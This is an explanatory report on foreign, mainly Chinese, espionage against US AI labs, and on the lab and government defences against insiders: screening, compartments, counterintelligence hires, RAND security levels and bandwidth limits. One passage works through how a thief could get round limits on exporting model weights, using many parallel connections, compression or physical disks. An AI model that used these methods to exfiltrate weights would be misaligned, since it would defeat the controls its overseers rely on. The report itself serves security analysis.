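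These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers had no list of all such scientists to sample from, and they ran the survey for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's case, so worried people were more likely to answer, as the researchers acknowledge. Nearly as many respondents blamed anti-Asian violence for their fear as blamed government investigations. And many of those who have thought about leaving will probably stay.

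The evidence on actual departures is mixed. Xie and colleagues tracked the addresses on scientific papers and found that junior researchers in most fields were returning to China in 2021 at five to six times the rate of 2005 to 2010. But the rate had already reached four to five times the earlier rate by 2018, and China was spending heavily to attract them. Those who left were few compared with those who stayed, but they include Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

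The work of people who stayed also suffered. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that researchers who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating such ties.

### The defence of the programme

Supporters of the initiative cite the size of the threat. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said that more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal American information and technology, and that the bureau opened a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours (House Homeland Security Committee (2025)). The Justice Department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that hacking, insider theft and research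 partnerships are parts of a single Chinese system and need a coordinated response.

The threat is real, but these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. An open investigation, like the one into Hu, reflects a suspicion. The 80 percent figure counts what prosecutors alleged, and it also depends on where they looked. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of 136 cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. The study inferred race from names, which is imprecise, and it acknowledges that some of the disparity may have harmless causes.

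Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative in February 2022. In the speech announcing this, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases under China's name had created a "harmful perception" of a lower standard for people with ties to that country. He thought the loss of trust could weaken security, because it alienated the communities that Chinese agents target. The department kept prosecuting Chinese espionage. For research cases, it promised to weigh whether the person had meant to deceive and whether national security was at stake, and to go easier on those who corrected their own omissions.

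### Why a good check still flags mostly innocent people

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of them spies. The lab buys a screening check that catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. No real check is known to be nearly this accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Other staff | 50 | 4,945 | 4,995 |
| Total | 54.5 | 4,945.5 | 5,000 |

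The check flags about 54 people, of whom four or five are spies, so a flagged employee is about 92 percent likely to be innocent. Honest staff outnumber spies by a thousand to one, so even with a tiny error rate the check flags more honest people than spies. If the lab had only one spy, about one in 57 flagged people would be guilty, and if it had none, the check would still flag 50 people.

The check is useful because it narrows the search from 5,000 people to 54, few enough for a security team to look at carefully. But a lab that dismissed all 54 would ruin the careers of about 50 innocent people to remove four or five spies, and might still have one left.

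A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about four spies and, on average, half an innocent person flagged. In practice, two checks often share their mistakes. An employee who visits parents in Shanghai every year may be flagged first for travel and then for foreign contacts, though both flags reflect the same visits. A different kind of evidence, such as logs showing what the person copied, is more useful.

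Nationality is a much worse check than the one in the table. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 5,000 staff are Chinese nationals and that four of the five spies are among them. A Chinese employee is then 16 times as likely to be a spy as a colleague of another nationality, but 996 of the 1,000 are still innocent, and anyone watching only that group will miss the fifth spy.

The investigation of Hu went wrong during the follow-up. He was flagged over a talent programme, and the agent came to believe the flag was mistaken, but the FBI then looked for something else. An investigator who keeps searching someone's records after the original suspicion has gone will often find a broken rule. Labs need to decide in advance what would clear a flagged employee, and stop investigating when they find it.

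### The dispute over foreign staff in 2026

In April 2026, two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many could access model weights, and which jobs, if any, were closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They did not ask about nationals of any other country. The senators cited Ding's conviction as proof of the danger, and four months later a judge acquitted him of the espionage charges.

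Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide and ended its own foreign employees' access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article also cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected.

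Dwoskin and colleagues wrote that Alfozan's arrest at OpenAI in October had set off a "fierce debate" about Silicon Valley's foreign workforce. But he is Saudi, so the senators' count would not have included him, and he reportedly held a green card, which exempts a person from the deemed-export rule.

OpenAI had been arguing for the opposite approach. In April, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for them to get citizenship faster. Faster citizenship would make staff less dependent on a visa, and so less exposed to what happened to Hu, but it would not help their relatives abroad.

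### The case for limits by nationality

The best argument for such limits is that China can pressure even loyal staff. A 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Many Chinese researchers also have family in China, where officials can reach them. Olsen described an alleged operation in which Chinese officials brought a man's elderly father to the United States to warn him that his family would suffer if he did not return to China.

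Vetting a person's past conduct is a poor defence against coercion, because an engineer may be honest when the lab checks them and receive a threatening call two years later. Limiting access to the weights by nationality could even protect employees, since someone who can't reach the weights can't hand them over. If the limit covered only the few dozen people who can copy weights, it would hardly affect most foreign staff. Governments restrict their own secret work in much the same way.

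This is a serious argument, but the danger it identifies comes from having relatives whom a government is willing to threaten. Citizenship is only a rough guide to that, because a naturalised American may have both parents in Beijing and a Chinese citizen may have no close family left in China. In their letter, the senators quote a report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people in general, but then ask only about Chinese nationals. A rule based on the report's claim would also have to cover American citizens of Chinese ancestry.

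### The case against

Labs that restricted hiring by nationality would lose people they can't easily replace. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now American citizens, so a nationality rule would affect a smaller share. But 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, and China is trying to recruit them back. A restriction that drove away enough talented people could give China more know-how than the spies it stopped would have taken.

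American employment law also limits screening by nationality. It generally forbids discrimination by national origin and, for citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, by citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. A lab that barred Chinese staff on its own initiative would be in a much weaker legal position than one following an export rule.

Screening Chinese staff would miss spies of other nationalities. The Cato Institute (2021) found that people born in China made up 12.4 percent of those identified as spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Its broad definition includes people who sold guns to Mexican drug cartels, so the Chinese share of technology theft is surely higher. CSIS, another think tank, looked only at Chinese espionage and found that about a tenth of the incidents involved people who weren't Chinese, usually Americans recruited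 by Chinese officials. Nearly half of its incidents were cyber espionage, so the share among insiders may be quite different. Dickson Yeo recruited Americans, some with security clearances. An intelligence service that knew labs were watching Chinese staff would have good reason to look for more people like them.

### Screening by role and conduct

Just Security proposes that labs adapt the "technology control plans" that defence and chip companies already use for foreign staff. The depth of vetting would depend on the damage a person could do. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government watch lists. Staff who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would face questions about travel, business interests and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face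 the strictest checks, repeated over time. Labs would also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

The middle tier is the weak point, because one of the proposed warning signs is continuing contact with nationals of a country of concern. Nearly every Chinese researcher has such contact, through parents and old classmates. If labs applied this test mechanically, they would be screening by nationality again. Concealment is a better warning sign than contact, since Ding's secret job and faked badge scans would have been suspicious in an employee of any nationality.

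Some limits by nationality would remain under this plan. Export rules have exceptions for citizens of partner countries but none for Chinese citizens, who would need individual licences for controlled work and could not do it until they were licensed. For military technology, the policy is to deny those licences. Just Security expects labs to keep some staff away from certain weapons tests for this reason, without restricting the rest of their work.

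People also disagree about whether screening should be secret. A California law gives job candidates the right to know about, and request a copy of, certain background reports that an employer orders from outside investigators. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs.

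Xi could have explained at once that his emails were about a different device, if anyone had asked him before the agents came to his door. A lab can't catch that kind of mistake if it acts on a recommendation that it can't examine and the employee can't answer. A real spy would learn something from reading the report behind the recommendation, but the lab could at least put the factual claims to the employee without revealing where they came from, and have someone who understands the work judge the reply.

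## What OpenAI, Anthropic and governments have done to protect lab staff and secrets

In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, coordinated with the State Department and talked to insiders at leading AI labs about how the labs guarded their work. The firm told The Washington Times (2024) that people were taking laptops to "the nearest Starbucks" to work on AI, and that some ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision. One insider described a security official who did not worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own, though a state that stole a model for its hackers would have no reason to enter it in a public ranking.

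Gladstone did not say which lab had which problem because it wanted to protect its sources, so the findings are hard for outsiders to check or for any lab to rebut. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment. The anecdotes are decent evidence that bad habits existed, but not of how common they were. Gladstone's technology chief said that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no evidence for that.

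### Restricted projects and checks on recruits

OpenAI now confines some sensitive work to restricted project groups, a practice known as "tenting". Members may discuss the project only with each other. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had used tenting while developing its o1 model, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection.

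By November 2026 OpenAI's offices also had turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Constantin, who summarises a later Financial Times report. Private and public meeting rooms were in separate areas with different access rules. Meta went further and put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI had in place in September, when Alfozan allegedly repeatedly appeared near an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter. If the separate areas already existed, they did not keep a recorder out of that room.

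Google and OpenAI have tightened their screening of applicants because of concern about Chinese spying, according to Xataka On's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern*, which relays another outlet's report. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk.

Anthropic was more specific in a filing with the US financial regulator before it listed its shares in November 2026. It said that job applicants using false identities had already targeted it and that it expected more. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings because investors can sue over one they left out. The report of false applicants is better evidence than the other warnings because Anthropic described it as something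 that had already happened. Anthropic did not say in that passage who the applicants were or whether it had hired any.

### What Anthropic's security standard left out

Anthropic ties its security to how dangerous it thinks its models are. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became its first model to fall under a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorise access to model weights and allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers.

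The ASL-3 standard was aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without state backing. Shortly before applying it, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude some insiders from the threats the standard covered. It excluded anyone who had or could request access to the systems that process model weights, and any insider whom a state had compromised. Those are roughly the people a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit. ASL-3 is therefore weaker against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the matching number, because RAND expects an SL3 lab to be able to stop them.

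Despite the exclusion, Anthropic had some protection against theft by its own staff, because a rule that two people must approve access works against an employee acting alone as well as against a hacker. But the company did not promise that its defences would stop an employee who already had access.

### Hiring former intelligence officers

AI companies have also hired people to catch spies. Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data, counted these counterintelligence hires, and Reuters compiled the figures, which appear in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026).

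| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | No figure given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | No figure given | No figure given | 16 |

The counts depend on which jobs Revelio classes as counterintelligence. The labs were also growing quickly, so these teams may have grown less relative to the rest of the staff than the counts suggest. Still, 33 hires in less than a year is a lot for a field in which few people have experience. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of qualified people.

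Both companies have also made more senior appointments. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in 2024, and in August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA. Such advisers can help a company reach government officials, but they are unlikely to do its daily security monitoring.

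Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the labs' job adverts, describes what the labs hire investigators to do. OpenAI wanted a senior investigator who could run a complex case for months, combining logs, door records, forensic evidence and interviews. The job also involves checking suppliers, and requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance. In early 2024, the company advertised for an "insider risk investigator" with three years' experience, at little more than half the pay.

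Anthropic splits the work between two jobs. A threat intelligence engineer tracks hacking groups that target AI labs, writes rules to detect them and exchanges information with other companies and governments. An internal risk investigator follows up alerts about staff, looks into outsiders who may be targeting them and conducts "sensitive interviews", as the job advert puts it. It makes sense for the same person to investigate outsiders and conduct interviews, because when a spy has approached an employee, nobody knows at first whether the employee is a victim, a witness or a suspect.

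Reporting a suspicious approach to company security seems to have worked in one recent case. IANS reports that an engineer in Google's AI division told The New York Times that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York, claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and told Google's security team, which later said she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, though the public can't judge the evidence against her. A member of the team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. Some of that increase may be because staff now know what to report.

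Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all told staff this year how to protect themselves. The tips include staying away from strangers at industry events and not sitting alone with a drink in a hotel bar. Avoiding strangers is hard for researchers who go to conferences to meet people. Some companies have discussed a worse idea, not sending single men to conferences abroad. That would not protect married employees, who can be blackmailed over an affair, and California law bars employers from treating staff differently because of their sex or marital status.

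Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, gives more useful advice in Ma's article. He lists warning signs such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, and encouragement to keep secrets. He also recommends giving colleagues a way to step in when an executive won't listen, because the executive may already be emotionally involved.

These teams can intrude deeply into people's private lives. The security chief of Verkada, a security technology company, recommends that firms whose work affects national security check recruits' finances and social media, use lie-detector tests where necessary, and review finances again after hiring. Financial checks make some sense because money trouble made two of Dickson Yeo's recruits easier to hire. Lie detectors are a poor choice because American law generally forbids private employers to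 require them, and Ana Montes passed one while spying for Cuba.

Huxiu also reports, citing foreign media, that OpenAI's security team opened the personal phones of the three safety researchers the company fired in October. The team allegedly found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. The messages were gone, and all three deny leaking. If the account is right, OpenAI used spy-hunting methods in a dispute over contact with a safety group.

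### What outsiders have tested

Almost everything in the last three sections comes from the labs, their adverts or unnamed sources. A company can truthfully say that it monitors insider risk even if its monitoring misses most of that risk. Google, for example, had badge checks and data-loss software when Ding was copying files.

Outside tests have mostly concerned software. In October 2026, Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's office systems through other companies' software, without involving a dishonest employee. No outsider is publicly known to have tested whether a frontier lab would notice one of its researchers copying model weights, or whether staff would report a fake recruiter.

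A lab could run such a test by having a hired team approach consenting volunteers under a cover story, or by having a trusted employee try to remove a harmless dummy file of the right size. It could then publish how long it took to notice the attempt without revealing the method.

### Why a slow connection protects weights and not ideas

A lab can guard against insiders without identifying them by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold its model weights. Anthropic announced early versions of these limits in May 2025, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI blocked outgoing connections unless someone had approved them.

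If a model's weights take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the lab limits outgoing data to 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, copying the weights out takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. Over a fast office connection of one gigabit a second, it would take about two and a quarter hours. The limit need not disrupt ordinary business, because most of what a model sends its users is text, and 10 megabits a second can carry about 1.25 million characters each second.

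The limit slows a theft, but the lab still has to detect it. Nine days of steady copying should be easy to notice, but Google had the records of Ding's uploads for more than a year before it looked at them. The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving the system. If each connection had its own limit, a thief using 100 connections could cut the nine days to about two hours. A thief could also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, which would reduce the model's quality somewhat, or avoid the network by carrying the file out on a disk.

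The same limit does little to slow documents down. A thousand documents of one megabyte each would take about 13 minutes, and a two-page note describing a new training method would take a few thousandths of a second. A limit low enough to block the note would also stop people from working. And an employee could explain the method over dinner without sending anything over the network.

### Why RAND puts compartments first

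Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, because an insight may exist in code, on a slide, in a chat channel and in several people's heads. A lab can't guard it in one place, as it can model weights, but it can reduce the number of places where each idea is kept and the number of people who know all of it.

In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers and 100 important secrets, a spy who recruits any one researcher can get all 100 secrets if everyone knows everything. If the lab divides its secrets into compartments so that only 50 researchers know each one, the average researcher knows five. But a recruiter will look for someone who knows more than average, so the protection is smaller than this average implies. How much smaller depends on how many people, such as executives and senior engineers, belong to many compartments.

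Compartmentalizing information limits the damage from an employee who is bribed, planted or merely talkative, even if the lab doesn't know who that employee is. The experts RAND consulted agreed strongly on this point, although they disagreed about much else.

### What the higher levels would change in a researcher's day

RAND's five insight security levels are cumulative. The first adds little to what a careful company already does, but from the second level up, staff would increasingly notice the changes.

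| Level | What a researcher would notice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Company-managed devices, approved browser extensions only, sensitive results shared only with teams that need them | Very little |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or USB drives for research, limits on copying text and taking screenshots, a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment, spot checks | Noticeable delays in ordinary work |
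| ISL4 | No wifi or outside devices in secure rooms, a second person present to open the most sensitive material, remote work only from approved places, reports on relationships, strict rules on foreign travel | Slower research and much less privacy |
| ISL5 | All work on protected insights in isolated buildings, government-style clearance, no one in two of the top compartments, restricted travel and perhaps living quarters on site | Years of construction, and a lab run like a secret government programme |

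Most of the measures RAND lists at ISL2, near the bottom of its scale, are cheap, and one of them is protection for whistleblowers. If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner over his memo to the board, it was failing to provide that protection.

ISL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. Software would monitor for unusual behaviour, and employees would have special access only while a task required it. Projects would have codewords, and the company's login system would enforce each project's membership. OpenAI's tents resemble these compartmented projects, and Anthropic's monitoring of insider risk also belongs at this level. Neither company has published enough for an outsider to judge whether it meets ISL3 as a whole.

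ISL4 assumes that an intelligence service may already have placed somebody inside. The operating system would keep compartments apart, so that a planted employee, even an administrator, could read files from only one area of research. Staff would have to take holidays and rotate duties, partly because irregularities tend to surface when the person hiding them is away. The lab would also plant decoy information of the kind Rippling used.

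A ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside servers might be the most expensive rule at this level for many companies. It would affect frontier labs less, because they can run their own models on their own machines. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that even an internal assistant, if it has access to the whole codebase, may reveal a compartment's secrets to somebody outside it. Alfozan's alleged questions about executives' meetings are a simple example of the problem. An assistant should have access only to what its user can already access.

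ISL5 conflicts most directly with how AI research is done. Researchers often combine a discovery about training data with another about a model's design, but under ISL5 nobody can be in two top compartments, so nobody could connect discoveries kept in separate ones. The lab could let a very small group see everything, but that would create the obvious target the rule is meant to prevent.

Experts at the 2025 workshop largely agreed that the strictest measures work and are costly, but disagreed over whether they were worth the cost for a given company. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. The recorder found at OpenAI sixteen months later supports taking room security seriously, although soundproof walls would not have stopped a device plugged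 in behind the television from recording.

RAND deliberately does not say which level a lab should choose. ISL3 looks like a reasonable minimum for any company that considers itself a target for foreign spies, since the two levels below it are not designed to stop an insider. Whether a lab should go higher depends on the secret it is protecting. Sealed buildings might be justified for a method that would let a small group make a dangerous model, but not for an idea that rivals will discover within weeks. The strictest sites take years to build and may need government help, so a lab that waits until it is certain it needs one will probably start too late.

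Compartments also make safety work harder, because someone who would have recognised a danger in a new training method may never hear of the method. A lab that adopts them needs a few safety staff who can look into every compartment, and their access means they will need the closest protection.

### What the US government offers

Governments can tell a lab things it can't find out alone, such as whether a friendly investor works for a foreign intelligence service. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed American agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect the companies' technology, and to help them vet staff. Little is publicly known about how many labs have accepted or what help they receive.

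OpenAI did not report its 2023 forum breach to the FBI, but it has had closer contact with the bureau in at least one case since. FBI agents arrested Alfozan nine days after the company found the recorder. The quick arrest doesn't show that OpenAI and the FBI routinely share information.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's technology theft (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives find the help one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*). Secrecy rules are probably part of the reason, since officials can't show a classified warning to an employee who lacks a security clearance. That may also explain why OpenAI wants an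 investigator who has one.

Defence contractors have a more regular arrangement for reporting suspicious contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees companies cleared for classified work, received more than 22,000 reports in its latest reporting year and identified about 2,900 incidents of foreigners seeking sensitive information or technology. Reports fell by about a third from the year before while incidents rose slightly, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the threat. The figures don't cover AI labs as a group. A similar channel for labs would let the government notice when the same fake recruiter approached staff at several companies, which no single lab can see.

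On 2 December 2026 The New York Times, citing six unnamed people, reported that the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the force in early 2023 to fight technology theft, and it had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. In a reply quoted by the news agency IANS, a White House official did not address the closure but said the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology.

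Prosecutors can still bring such cases without the strike force, and they won Ding's conviction and charged Alfozan in 2026. But they may have lost a standing group of people who know both export rules and criminal law. In November, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Its stated purpose includes guarding against foreign states that misuse advanced AI, but it is unclear whether it will also try to stop those states from recruiting the people who build AI models.

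### Whether the White House accord covers insiders

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

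"Internal controls" could easily include controls on staff. Financial auditors routinely check who can get into a company's accounting system, and an AI auditor could likewise check who can copy model weights and whether one person can do it alone. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. An auditor with that aim might examine a model thoroughly without checking who had access to it.

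The January standards should make this clearer. If they cover insiders, outsiders would get their first regular look at defences now known mostly from company statements. The auditors would need careful vetting because, like METR, they would learn the secrets of several labs.

### China's limits on its own AI staff

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned.

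The Information reported soon afterwards that some staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, could no longer travel abroad freely because its parent company was holding their passports. Officials had also reportedly warned recruiters not to approach its employees. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. China's Ministry of State Security, Xu Yanjun's former employer, warns the public about foreign spies who pose as recruiters or consultants, as MI5 does in Britain.

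If the reports are right, some Chinese researchers are already subject to travel rules that RAND reserves for its two highest levels. These rules would make Xu's method harder to use against China, because it depended on getting an engineer to travel for a lecture. They would do less against an approach like Yeo's, which began with an online job advert.

Nobody outside China is known to have measured whether the travel limits have prevented any leaks. Researchers who can't travel hear less about other people's work and may resent an employer that keeps their passports. Some may decide to leave for good while they still can, and take what they know with them.
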